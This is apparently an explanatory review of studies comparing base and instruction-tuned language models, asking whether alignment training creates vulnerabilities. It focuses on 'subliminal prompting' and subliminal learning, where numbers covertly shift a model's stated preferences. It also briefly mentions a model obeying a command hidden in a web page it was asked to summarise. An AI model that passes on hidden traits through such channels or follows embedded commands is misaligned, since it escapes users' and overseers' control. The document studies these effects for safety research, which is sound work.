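# Does alignment training create vulnerabilities that base models lack? Evidence from comparing base and instruction-tuned models

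## Base models, instruct models and what a comparison between them can show

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an instruct model, an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Many developers release both versions, so researchers can give this matched pair the same task and see where the two differ.

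Among other things, researchers look for hidden channels, routes through which content changes what a model does even though it should not matter to the answer or a reader would not notice it. In the number effect, for example, telling a model that it loves a certain number changes the probability that it names a certain animal as its favourite. Some of these influences appear in an instruct model but not in its base model, even when both contain the internal structure that seems to carry them. Alignment training may have opened the channel in some cases, since developers try to make a model safe during post-training. But a gap between the two models can have other causes, and the result depends a good deal on how the experimenter asked the question.

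### How a base model becomes an instruct model

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which documents an open multilingual model, explains that instruct versions were released because talking to a base model gives little sense of how good it is.

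Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example answers. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) represents the data as pairs (x, y), where x is an instruction and y is a satisfactory response. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text it predicts now consists of an assistant's replies.

Preference training follows, on triples (x, y⁺, y⁻): an instruction and two responses, with y⁺ the preferred one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically fit a reward model to such choices and then train the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and minimises

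$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

where π is the model in training, π_ref a frozen reference copy (normally the SFT model), σ the logistic function and β a constant. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both gains measured from the reference copy. Many recent recipes then add more reinforcement learning. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes over a million SFT examples, then DPO, then an online reinforcement-learning stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, use SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind in which a program can often check the answer.

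Post-training also gives the model a chat format. Special marker tokens open and close each turn, a system message may come first, and the model learns to write the assistant's turn. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, cites several studies which suggest that much of what chat training adds is found at the marker tokens between the user's text and the answer. So an experimenter who gives the instruct model a chat prompt and the base model plain text has changed both the model and the prompt format.

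### Looking inside the model

Almost all of these models are transformers. In a transformer, every token in the prompt has a vector, and each layer reads that vector and adds something to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, it has 3,584 numbers per token and passes through 42 layers. The unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the last vector into scores. The score for "owl" is, up to some rescaling, the dot product of that vector with the row for "owl".

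Researchers often find that a concept varies along one direction in the residual stream. The simplest way to get such a direction is a difference in means. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, collects prompts that request a technical explanation of something and prompts that request an explanation by analogy, averages the residual stream at the last prompt token over each set, and subtracts:

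$$v = \mu_{\mathrm{analogy}} - \mu_{\mathrm{literal}}$$

Steering then adds the direction v back while the model runs, changing the activation x at some layer to x′ = x + αv, where α sets the strength. If the model now starts to explain by analogy when given a plain request, the direction affects its behaviour. If steering has no useful effect at any layer or strength, the direction appears causally inert in this test.

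Patching copies an internal state from one run into another. For example, a researcher can run the base model on a prompt, store its residual stream at the tokens of the question, and insert those vectors into the SFT model partway through its run on the same prompt. If the SFT model's answers then move towards the base model's, the difference between the two models' answers depends on the states at those positions.

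These tools are needed because a model's internal state can contain information that doesn't shape its answers. Information is decodable if a simple classifier (a probe) can read it from the internal state, even if the model makes no use of it. Laubrock demonstrated this by asking six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. He scored both the models' answers and a set of probes with d′, a measure from signal detection theory on which 0 is chance and negative values mean that the model or probe orders the texts backwards. Probes reached a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper segments and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' answers mostly scored near zero, and some scored far below it. For example, the post-trained Qwen3 8B (from Alibaba's Qwen series) scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments.

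Post-training made the answers worse by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), and they got worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. But it improved answers about whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Probes decoded the truth of these statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect it, and post-training corrected those answers.

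However, a successful probe shows only that the information can be decoded, and sometimes that is because it was already obvious in the prompt. On the chat messages, a classifier that used only word frequencies beat the median probe (1.73), and a probe on the average input embedding, before any layer had processed it, scored 1.48.

### Three ways to read a gap

Suppose an irrelevant sentence in the prompt changes the instruct model's answers but not the base model's. Post-training may have built a mechanism that did not exist before. Alternatively, the structure may already have been in the base model, where it could be decoded but had no effect until post-training connected it to the output. Or the base model may have the same weakness, but the prompt failed to expose it because it was written as an instruction.

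The possibility that the prompt failed is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the chat instruction is "What is your favourite animal? Answer with one word." An instruct model puts most of its probability on animal names, so one can see whether an extra sentence moves some of it from "dog" to "owl". A base model may spread its probability over a line break, a second survey question, or a remark by an imagined forum user. The share left for "owl" is then tiny, and a change in it is not very informative. If the prompt is instead a sentence to complete, "My favourite animal is the", the base model also has to produce an animal, or something close to one, and an influence that was invisible under the instruction could well appear.

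The template around a question can greatly affect how a base model responds. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models 500 mathematics questions, either bare or inside a template, and had another model classify each response as an answer or a continuation of the text. Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often with a suitable template, while Qwen2.5 base models answered every time without one. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% with the bare question, 26.5% with its own model family's template, and 0.0% with a template that describes a conversation between a user and an assistant. Testing it with only the last template would have wrongly suggested that the base model cannot do mathematics.

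Laubrock took reasonable precautions. For the main comparison, he gave base and post-trained models the same plain prompt, and he treated results from chat prompts as confounded. He also recorded how much probability each model placed on the two permitted answer words, and left conditions under 30% out of the inferential comparisons. This rule excluded both Gemma 3 base models on the negated statements (18% and 25%), though he later traced them as a declared exception. He also tested models with worked examples before the question, which let a base model pick up the task from the pattern. With 16 labelled texts in the prompt, the post-trained models still separated human from AI texts less well than their base models in all five comparisons, so a misunderstood task is unlikely to explain that gap.

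Ideally, an experiment would test each model on both the instruction and the sentence to complete. A gap between the models that also appears on completions, where both give sensible answers, is much better evidence about training than a gap on instructions alone.

If the prompt did reach the base model, the difference between the models could still come from new structure or from existing structure that training put to use. The second explanation is favoured when a direction can be decoded in the base model but steering along it has an effect only in the instruct model. Real cases may involve both. When Laubrock patched states between checkpoints for the negated statements, the repair from about the middle of the network onward was at the positions after the statement, where the model turns what it has encoded into an answer. In earlier layers, the encoding of the statement itself also contributed,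 strongly in one of the four models he traced.

Base and instruct models can also each outperform the other for ordinary reasons. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compares base and instruct versions of Qwen3 on two small grammatical tasks. The base models were slightly better at choosing "a" or "an" before a noun, and the instruct models were clearly better at choosing "is" or "are" when the choice depended on arithmetic. The paper's explanation is that the "a"/"an" task resembles pretraining text, while mathematics is a focus of instruction tuning.

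### What a released pair leaves out

The base and instruct models in a released pair differ by all of post-training. For Qwen2, Yang and colleagues list code, mathematics, instruction-following, creative writing, role-playing and safety among the domains of the post-training data. A gap between Qwen2 and Qwen2-Instruct could come from any of these or from their combination, so attributing it to RLHF, let alone to safety training, is a guess. Narrowing down the cause requires checkpoints from between the two models. *BODHI* (2026) notes that popular vendors do not release them, and its researchers trained most of their own. Sometimes the base model is not released either, as Ettinger and colleagues report for Qwen3 32B. Some comparisons also use mismatched pairs. For example, Malíčková's *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026) compares the base model of Llama 3 with the instruct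 model of Llama 3.1.

The intermediate stages are public for several open model families. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announce such releases for their own models. Three studies from October 2026 list others that they used: *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), *Coopshift* (2026) and *Not X, but When* (2026).

| Family | Checkpoints after the base model | Source |
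|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (1B to 32B) | SFT, DPO, final | *Answering in the User's Variety* |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | SFT, DPO, final; at 7B also reinforcement learning straight from the base model | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 8B (built on Llama 3.1) | SFT, DPO, final | *Answering in the User's Variety* |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, final | Laubrock |
| Instella-MoE | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | *Instella-MoE Technical Report* |
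| SmolLM2 1.7B, Zephyr 7B | SFT, DPO | *Coopshift* |
| InternLM2 7B | SFT, online RLHF | *Coopshift* |
| MiMo | SFT | *Not X, but When* |

Researchers who have used these checkpoints have not always found the largest change at the preference stage. On the textbook summaries in Laubrock's study, OLMo 2 went from −0.12 to −0.50 at SFT and then hardly changed (−0.46 after DPO, −0.44 at the end). Apertus fell from +0.43 to −0.04, also at SFT. Olmo 3 Instruct was a clear exception. On the chat messages, it was at −0.09 after SFT and dropped to −0.30 only after DPO. Someone who tested only the base and final models might have attributed all of these changes to "RLHF".

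Comparing checkpoints doesn't always isolate the effect of one training stage. The stage after SFT is DPO in some model families and online reinforcement learning in others, so a result pooled across families mixes the effects of different training methods. The stages also come in a fixed order, so any change measured after DPO is a change in a model that SFT has already altered. The Olmo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model are useful here because they skip SFT.

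### Base models that have already seen instructions

The other limit is that some base models have already been trained on instruction data. Yang and colleagues state that they mixed such data into the pretraining of Qwen2, partly to improve instruction-following. The documentation is less clear for Qwen2.5, whose base models appear in many of the relevant experiments. Xu writes that its pretraining ended with a phase on data of SFT quality and cites the technical report, but the report's pretraining section describes no such phase. It does describe text generated by Qwen2's instruct models, with a focus on mathematics, code and knowledge. The behaviour of the Qwen2.5 base models also suggests that they saw instruction data. Liu and colleagues suspect that they were trained on questions joined to their answers. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) found that they put the final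 answer in a box when asked, while Llama 3 base models were too inconsistent for the paper's training method to work.

Qwen is not the only example. Olmo 3 has some of the best intermediate checkpoints available, but Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the middle phase of its base training. They also publish the data, so others can check what the base model saw. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) says that recent Llama and Mistral base models may have been trained on other models' output, and that OpenAI's older davinci-002 is preferable because it is relatively clean. In tests by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3-Base gave the fewest answers to bare questions, and they call it nearly a pure base model.

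This confound can mislead in either direction. If a Qwen 2.5 base model shares a weakness with its instruct model, the weakness may still come from instruction data seen early in training. If a base model trained on less instruction data shows no weakness, it may be unable to do the task. The problem is hard to avoid because the base models that are easiest to test with instructions are also the most likely to have trained on them. Xu encountered both difficulties. Steering towards analogies had an effect in Qwen 2.5 base models but almost none in Gemma 2 base models, and he concedes that the Gemma models' failure to follow instructions makes it hard to tell whether the direction is inert or the models are generally incapable.

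### What counts as a vulnerability

For these comparisons, a model can sensibly be said to have a vulnerability if certain content reliably changes its behavior compared with a control without that content. The content must either have no legitimate bearing on the task or be something that a person reading the prompt or training data would overlook. Post-training created the vulnerability only if the base model does not show it on a test that could detect it in a base model.

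Ordinary instruction-following complicates this. Yang and colleagues present the capacity to follow instructions as something post-training is meant to produce. An instruct model told to reply in French changes its output completely, while a base model may just carry on in English. The prompt controls the instruct model's behaviour far more, and nobody would call that a flaw. But a model uses the same capacity when it obeys a command buried in a web page that the user only wanted summarised. The two cases differ in who wrote the command and whether they were entitled to give it, which the text alone may not reveal. If all obedience counts as a vulnerability, then alignment training creates vulnerabilities almost by definition, and no experiment is needed to show it.

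Excluding every prompt that looks like an instruction would be too strict. "You love owls" is in effect a request to play a part, and an instruct model that then names the owl as its favourite animal is following that request. "You love the number 87" has the same form. If it also makes "owl" more likely, obedience can explain why the model adopts a love of 87, but not why "owl" became more likely. A workable test is whether someone who read the prompt would have predicted the change, and nobody would predict that a prompt about 87 makes "owl" more likely.

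## Number prompts that change a model's favourite animal

The number prompt comes from *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025). They were studying subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's liking for owls by training on lists of numbers that the teacher wrote. They suspected that particular numbers carry the preference, and that mentioning one of them in a prompt might therefore make a model favour owls without any further training. They call this subliminal prompting.

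To find a number associated with owls, Zur and colleagues told Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct in its system message to like owls, and then asked for its favourite animal. The most likely next token was "owl", and the most likely number was 087. They then told the model that it loves the number 087 and asked for its favourite animal again. "Owl", which had a baseline probability of 1%, was now among the five most likely tokens, though the fifth most likely token can still be quite improbable. The change was clearer for another pair, where telling the model that it loves the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%.

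The prompt worked for 12 of 18 animals, including bears, cats and penguins. It failed for others, including bulls, dogs and lions. Zur and colleagues attribute the effect to some unrelated tokens overlapping in the unembedding matrix, which they have to do because a model has far more tokens than dimensions in which to represent them.

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, uses the same protocol and gives the wording of the prompts. In the system message, the experimenter tells the model that it loves the number, that it thinks about the number all the time and that the number is its favourite, then adds, "Imbue your answers with your love for the number." The user asks for the model's favourite animal, and the experimenter starts the reply with "My favorite animal is the" for the model to complete.

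The instruct model is explicitly asked to let the number influence its answers, so only its choice of animal needs explaining. For some pairs, even the choice isn't very odd. One standard pair is 747 and eagles, and a person asked to name an animal in the spirit of 747 might also think of something that flies. The connection between 23 and cats is much harder to see.

*Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, a student poster by Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues, reports a similar jump, from 1% to 93%. When they wrote the number in other ways, the animal's probability still reached 75% with a Roman encoding, 71% with a Chinese one and 34% with a Thai one, so the effect doesn't depend on one exact token. Perhaps the model treats the different spellings as the same number. Or perhaps much of the increase comes from the sentence about loving something, whatever number it contains. Testing this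 would require running the same sentence with unrelated numbers.

It is also unclear which model the number 087 came from. Velmurugan found that two models of the later Qwen3 series split a three-digit number into separate tokens. If Qwen-2.5 does the same, 087 can't have appeared as a single entry in its list of likely tokens. *Was it owl a dream*, a LessWrong post, mentions that the published code interchangeably uses 1B and 8B models, apparently from Meta's Llama series. Llama 3 models have single tokens for three-digit numbers, so the example may come from one of them.

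### The same prompt in a base model

Zur and colleagues reported results for instruct models only. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, also tested a base model. Most of their paper concerns small networks that classify handwritten digits, but one section compares the billion-parameter base model Llama-3.2-1B with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They reasoned that if the geometry of the unembedding matrix fully explains the number effect, the base model should show the effect about as strongly as the instruct model, because it has an unembedding matrix too.

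They put "you love n" in the system prompt, where n is a number, and asked a fixed question about the model's favourite animal. Then they read off the probability that the next token was the animal in the plural, such as "owls". For the baseline they asked the same question with an empty system prompt. Their measure is the ratio

$$\rho(a,n)=\frac{P(a\mid \text{"you love } n\text{"})}{P(a\mid \varnothing)}$$

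where a is the animal and ∅ the empty system prompt. At a ratio of 1, adding the sentence made no difference. They chose numbers as Zur and colleagues had, by telling the model that it loves the animal and taking the number or numbers that gain the most probability. Where they tried several numbers for an animal, they report the highest ratio.

They first ran the instruct model on 56 animals, from mammals to arachnids, to check whether the four animals from the earlier work (owls, eagles, elephants and wolves) were unusually strong examples. Of the 56 animals, 52 had a ratio above 1 and 35 had a ratio above 10. The original four were not significantly more extreme than four animals drawn at random (p = 0.21).

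To compare the instruct model with the base model, Chauhan and Shah used the original four animals and 16 others chosen at random from this set. The ratio was above 1 for 18 of the 20 animals in the instruct model, but for only one in the base model. Corresponding entries of the two models' unembedding matrices had a correlation of 0.979, so post-training had barely changed the matrix. Chauhan and Shah conclude that the geometry is necessary for the effect but not sufficient, and that it affects behaviour only after alignment training. If the test of the base model was fair, it shows that the geometry isn't sufficient, but they can't conclude that it is necessary because they tested no model that lacks it.

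The individual animals are worth a look, because the count of 18 doesn't quite fit with another list in the paper. Chauhan and Shah sort animals into those for which tuning created the effect and those for which it is absent in both models:

| Animal | Highest ratio in the instruct model | How Chauhan and Shah class it |
|---|---|---|
| Eagles | 499.9 | created by tuning |
| Hawks | 451.7 | created by tuning |
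| Owls | 156.0 | created by tuning |
| Zebras | 132.1 | created by tuning |
| Elephants | 1.9 | absent in both models |
| Cats | 1.5 | absent in both models |
| Dolphins | 0.9 | absent in both models |
| Dogs | 0.1 | absent in both models |

The paper counts 18 of 20 animals above 1 but lists four as having no effect, which would leave only 16. The explanation seems to be that elephants and cats, at 1.9 and 1.5, are included in the total but listed as having no real effect. *The Owl Was Never in the Data* (Chauhan, 2025), an earlier blog report on the same experiments, supports this. It reports 16 effects that tuning created and none that came from pretraining, which leaves four of the 20 animals without one. The cut-off for a real effect must therefore be above 1.9, though neither text states it. The gap between the models is similar either way, at 18 against 1 for effects above 1 and 16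 against 0 with the higher cut-off. However, the first count includes effects that the researchers themselves do not treat as real.

The effect of number prompts on cats illustrates how little carries over from one model to another. In Zur and colleagues' experiment, the most effective number raised the probability of "cat" to 90%. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the most effective number made "cats" only 1.5 times as likely as before.

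### What a large ratio means

The ratios in the blog report go up to 3,363, for hamsters. Since no probability can exceed 1, the baseline probability for hamsters must have been below 0.03%. A word that starts that low can become a hundred times more likely and still be an unlikely answer.

Chauhan and Shah noticed that this distorts any analysis of which animals are most susceptible. When they regressed the logarithm of the ratio on the logarithm of the baseline probability, rare animals appeared to respond far more strongly, and the baseline accounted for most of the variation (R² = 0.699). But the baseline is also the denominator of the ratio, so this relationship can appear even if rarity has no influence on a word's final probability. The regression therefore does not establish that rare words are especially easy to influence.

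Suppose the number prompt raises every animal to a probability of 0.01, whatever its baseline was:

| Baseline | With the number prompt | Ratio | Absolute lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

All three animals end up equally likely, and yet the ratio suggests that the prompt is a hundred times as powerful for the rarest as for the most common. The general reason is easy to see. Write b for the log of the baseline and q for the log of the probability with the prompt. The log ratio is q − b, and the slope of its regression on b is

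$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q-b,\;b)}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,b)}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}-1$$

If q is unrelated to b, the first term is zero and the slope is −1, so the subtraction alone produces a strong negative relationship.

To correct this, Chauhan and Shah replaced the ratio with the absolute lift, Δ = P(a | "you love n") − P(a | ∅), and ran the regression again. R² fell from 0.699 to 0.093. The slope was −0.006, so an animal with ten times the baseline probability gained about 0.6 percentage points less, and the 95% interval (−0.02 to +0.01) included zero. Using log odds instead doesn't help, because they are nearly the same as log probabilities when probabilities are small, and R² stayed at 0.702. Chauhan and Shah conclude that the apparent frequency bias is largely an artefact, and they warn that regressing log(P/Q) on log Q risks the same error in other studies.

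The warning is a good one, but the correction works less well than they suggest, because the absolute lift also depends on the baseline. In the last column of the example, the lift falls from 0.0099 to 0 even though rarity plays no part. The problem goes away only when the prompted probability is much larger than the baseline. A low R² is also less informative for absolute lifts, because a few animals with big gains can dominate the fit while dozens of others are near zero.

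Whether the frequency bias is an artefact also depends on what one expects a prompt to do. Chauhan and Shah's argument works if prompted probabilities are unrelated to baseline probabilities. But as they note, a prompt might instead add the same amount to the score of every animal word. For rare words, this multiplies each probability by about the same factor, so the slope should be 0, and a negative slope would be a real bias towards rare words. The slope they measured, −0.545, lies between the two predictions. By the formula above, an animal ten times as likely as another at baseline was still about 2.9 times as likely with the number prompt, so the prompt seems to have reduced the differences between animals without erasing them.

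In the earlier blog report, Chauhan went further and claimed that 78% of the variance in effect sizes is a measurement artefact. That can't be right, because the artefact is one of five factors in his regression, which together explain only 73% of the variance. He seems to have misread a regression coefficient (−0.783) as a share of variance. The later paper doesn't repeat the claim.

### Two counts of the same animals

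By ratio, 52 of the 56 animals show the effect, but by absolute lift, Chauhan and Shah count 41. This difference is odd because both measures compare the same two positive numbers. For a given animal, number and prompt, the ratio is above 1 exactly when the lift is above 0. Changing the measure should change how large the effects look but not how many animals show them.

The discrepancy probably arises because the appendix defines the reported ratio as the maximum over the numbers tried. Suppose "newts" becomes more likely with one number and less likely with two others. Its highest ratio is above 1, so it counts. It may not count if the lift is averaged over the three numbers or taken from just one of them. Using the largest lift wouldn't create a discrepancy, because the baseline is the same for every number, so the number with the largest lift also has the highest ratio. This explanation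 is a guess, since Chauhan and Shah don't say how they combined the lifts. They may also have treated very small lifts as zero.

If the guess is right, 11 animals count as affected only because each was scored using the best of several numbers. If a sentence about a number were as likely to raise an animal's probability as to lower it, at least one of two numbers would raise it 75% of the time, and at least one of four would do so 94% of the time. The paper's figure is 93%. The match may be a coincidence, particularly as Chauhan and Shah don't state how many numbers they tried for each animal, and chance alone wouldn't produce ratios in the hundreds. But the count of animals with ratios above 1 is weak evidence when each ratio comes from the best of an unknown number of tries.

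*Was it owl a dream* raises a similar worry about how Zur and colleagues pick their numbers. It examines data they published for ten animals, showing how much each number's logit (the score before conversion to a probability) changes when the model is told it loves the animal. For peacocks, every number's logit rose by around 9. For octopuses, every number's logit fell by at least 0.06. The choice of animal mattered much more than the choice of number, and the "entangled" numbers may be no more than the upper tail of a noisy distribution. This was one night's work, and the author doesn't claim to have proved anything, but the pattern shows that a sentence about loving something can move a whole class of tokens up or down together.

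### Why the base model fell below 1

The same thing may well have happened to the animal words in the base model, where only one animal of 20 had a ratio above 1. If the number sentence had no effect on the base model, every ratio would be 1. If it had disturbed the model's answers at random, about half the ratios would be above 1, or more than half, because Chauhan and Shah report the maximum. With even odds for each animal, a result of one or none out of 20 would occur about once in 50,000 tries. This assumes that the animals move independently. They probably don't, and the obvious reason would be that the sentence pushes them all in the same direction. So the number sentence probably did affect the base model, by making nearly every animal less likely.

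It might for mundane reasons. Text that opens with a statement about loving 087 is more likely to continue with numbers than text that opens with a question about animals. The prompt format could also matter, as it did in Liu and colleagues' mathematics tests. Chauhan and Shah describe the number sentence as part of a system prompt, but don't say whether they gave the base model chat markers or plain text.

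The trouble is that the baseline has no sentence at all. The ratio therefore mixes the effect of adding any "you love" sentence with the effect of the particular number. Let P̄(a) be the average probability of animal a when the sentence contains some other number. Then

$$\rho(a,n)=\frac{P(a\mid \text{"you love } n\text{"})}{\bar P(a)}\times\frac{\bar P(a)}{P(a\mid\varnothing)}$$

The first factor is the number effect, meaning how much more likely 087 makes "owls" than an arbitrary number would. The second is the effect of the sentence. Suppose that in a base model the sentence cuts the probability of "owls" to a twentieth of its baseline, while 087 makes "owls" ten times as likely as other numbers do. The ratio is 10 × 1/20 = 0.5, so the model counts as unaffected even though it strongly links 087 to owls. Now suppose that in an instruct model the sentence makes "owls" twenty times as likely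 and the choice of number makes no difference. The ratio is 20, so the model counts as vulnerable to a hidden channel that it doesn't have. Chauhan and Shah's results don't rule out that something like this produced much of the gap between their two models.

Their own regression gives some reason to take the second case seriously. In the instruct model, the prompt evened out the differences between animals. "Dogs", which one would expect to be a default answer, dropped to a tenth of its baseline probability, while some rare animals became hundreds or thousands of times more likely. A sentence could do this with any number in it, by making the model less sure of its usual answer and spreading the probability over less usual ones. Plural forms could also gain probability for grammatical reasons. If the unprompted model tends to answer "owl" and the word "love" makes it answer something like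 "I love owls", then "owls" becomes more likely without any change in how much the model favours the animal.

However, the sentence can't explain all of Zur and colleagues' results. When their prompt used 23, all animals other than cats had a combined probability of at most 10%. If the sentence alone caused this, the same would happen with every number, and no other animal could have become a likely answer. Some of the effect on the Qwen model must therefore depend on the number, unless cats were their only large success.

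### Preference circuits or instruction-following

Chauhan and Shah offer two explanations for the gap. The first is that SFT and RLHF teach a model to activate certain internal circuits when it is given an instruction about preferences, and that these circuits make use of the geometry of the unembedding matrix. The second is that an instruct model treats "you love 087" as an instruction and a base model doesn't, so the gap isn't specific to preferences. They accept that their data fit both explanations.

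The two explanations have different implications for safety. If post-training builds a preference circuit with unwanted side effects, developers could look for the training data responsible and perhaps change it. But if the gap is due to instruction-following in general, it may not come from any particular data.

To decide between these two explanations, Chauhan and Shah propose a neutral prompt, such as "the number is n", which mentions the number without expressing love for it. If the effect requires a preference circuit, this prompt shouldn't raise the animal's probability. If the effect comes from instruction-following, the probability should still rise in the instruct model but not in the base model. They call this control "the decisive next test", but they didn't run it. It would have taken very little computation, since only a sentence in the prompt changes.

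The control with "The number is 087" is worth running, but it might not show whether the effect comes from a preference circuit or from instruction-following. If the effect disappears, either explanation could still be right, because the sentence doesn't ask for anything and a model that merely follows instructions might ignore it too. If the effect remains, that would count against a preference circuit, but it wouldn't establish instruction-following, because ordinary association between words could have the same result. For example, a text that mentions 747 makes words about flight more likely, in a base model as much as in an instruct model.

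The neutral prompt also doesn't solve the problem of the sentence, because it changes the sentence and keeps the number. A more useful control would keep "you love n", substitute a few hundred unrelated numbers, and check whether "owl" is more likely with 087 than with the rest. Running this on both models would directly measure the first factor in the formula above. The candidate numbers should also come from each model separately. Chauhan and Shah don't state whether the base model's numbers were chosen using its own probabilities or the instruct model's. If they used the instruct model's, the base model was at a disadvantage from the start.

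For the base model, the question should also be rewritten as a sentence to complete. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) adapted their tests to base models by measuring a preference as the probability that the animal is the next token after a prompt about preferences. They also measured the word's probability where it would make no sense, such as after an arithmetic question, to check that it hadn't become more likely everywhere. They studied training on numbers rather than prompting with them, but found that such training can give a small base model, Pythia-160M, a preference for an animal. So at least one base model can connect numbers with animals in some form before any alignment training.

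Chauhan and Shah describe their claim about the result's origin as "suggestive rather than established", because they compared two language models without intervening inside either. They also note that they used a single small model, and they name larger models, of 7B and above, as the most important open question.

The claim is firmer elsewhere. The comparison section is headed "Instruction Tuning Creates the Vulnerability". The full paper's abstract says the effect "appears to be activated by alignment training", but Chauhan and Shah dropped "appears to be" from the abstract on the ICML website. Chauhan wrote in the blog report that alignment training itself creates the vulnerability and that the effect requires RLHF. Even if the experiment is otherwise sound, it can't support the claim about RLHF, because he tested no checkpoints between the two models.

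Chauhan and Shah recommend that auditors examine the instruct model, because searching the pretraining data for such links would miss the effect. This advice is sensible whichever explanation is correct, since the instruct model is the one people will use as an assistant.

### Larger models and other families

Velmurugan's experiments go some way towards answering the question about size, though only for instruct models. He used 18 animals and 1,110 numbers on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and his measure avoids the problem of the sentence. For each animal a, he computed a correlation across all the numbers n:

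$$r_a=\mathrm{corr}_n\{\log P(n\mid \text{love } a),\ \log P(a\mid \text{love } n)\}$$

Velmurugan tests whether the numbers that become likely when the model is prompted to love owls also make "owl" likely when the model is prompted to love the number. The prompt's wording is otherwise the same for every number, so if it raises or lowers the probability of "owl" equally for all of them, the correlation doesn't change. Because Velmurugan uses all the numbers, the result doesn't depend on the best few.

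The average correlation between the two directions, from animal to number and from number to animal, was 0.109 in the 8B model and 0.085 in the 70B model. The interval for the difference (−0.056 to +0.009) includes zero, so there is no clear sign that the link weakens with size. The link is weak in both models, with one direction accounting for only about 1% of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation). The standard way of finding an effective number, by looking at which numbers a love of owls makes likely, is therefore a poor guide for most numbers, and striking pairs such as 23 and "cat" are not representative. Numbers in the prompt could still have large effects on the animal that the other direction fails to predict.

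Velmurugan found no positive link in two small Qwen3 models. These models split numbers into digits, so he scored each number by multiplying the probabilities of its digits. For three-digit numbers, the correlation was −0.050 in the 0.6B model and −0.048 in the 1.7B model. When he instead pooled numbers of one, two and three digits and averaged the log probability per token, the correlations became +0.097 and +0.233. These positive correlations came entirely from differences between short and long numbers, and they turned slightly negative once he standardised the scores within each length. The Qwen3 models also differ from the Llama models in size, training data and architecture, so he doesn't attribute the missing link to the tokenizer. Still, the result shows that being an instruct model isn't enough to produce the number effect in the form that Zur and colleagues describe.

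None of this work repeats the comparison with a base model. As of October 2026, Chauhan and Shah's single base and instruct pair seems to be the only published case. Theirs is also the only study in Velmurugan's table of the closest earlier work with a difference between base and instruct models. Repeating the comparison on OLMo 2 1B would take little compute, since it is about the same size as the model they used. Running the same prompts on its SFT and DPO checkpoints would also show at which stage of post-training the ratios change.

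## Whether the geometry of the output vocabulary explains the number effect

Chauhan and Shah concluded from the gap between 18 of 20 animals and one that post-training activates a structure that pretraining had left in the unembedding matrix. That conclusion holds only if the structure helps cause the number effect. Post-training may instead have changed the layers that compute the answer, so that they link 087 to owls independently of the matrix. The matrix would then be one of many features the two models share, and it would not explain the effect.

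### How raising one score can raise another

The unembedding matrix has far more rows than columns. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) lists 256,000 tokens (rows) and 2,304 dimensions (columns) for Gemma-2-2B, and 151,936 tokens and 1,536 dimensions for Qwen2.5-1.5B. At most 2,304 of Gemma's rows can be linearly independent, so the model can't set every token's score separately. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck, after the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities.

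Three tokens in two dimensions are enough to show it. Give them these rows, each of length 1:

$$u_{\mathrm{owl}}=(1,\,0),\qquad u_{\mathrm{dog}}=(0,\,1),\qquad u_{087}=(0.6,\,-0.8)$$

Scores are dot products with the last residual-stream vector h, and the row for 087 is 0.6 times the row for "owl" minus 0.8 times the row for "dog", so the scores obey

$$s_{087}=0.6\,s_{\mathrm{owl}}-0.8\,s_{\mathrm{dog}}$$

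for every possible h. Suppose the model starts at h = (0, 2), where it strongly prefers "dog", and something then moves h two units along one of the rows:

| | h | owl | dog | 087 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 2) | 11.6% | 86.0% | 2.4% |
| Moved along the row for "owl" | (2, 2) | 47.8% | 47.8% | 4.3% |
| Moved along the row for 087 | (1.2, 0.4) | 52.7% | 23.7% | 23.7% |

Making "owl" more likely nearly doubles the probability of 087, and making 087 more likely has an even larger effect on "owl", partly because the row for 087 points away from "dog". This is the link Zur and colleagues mean when they call two tokens entangled.

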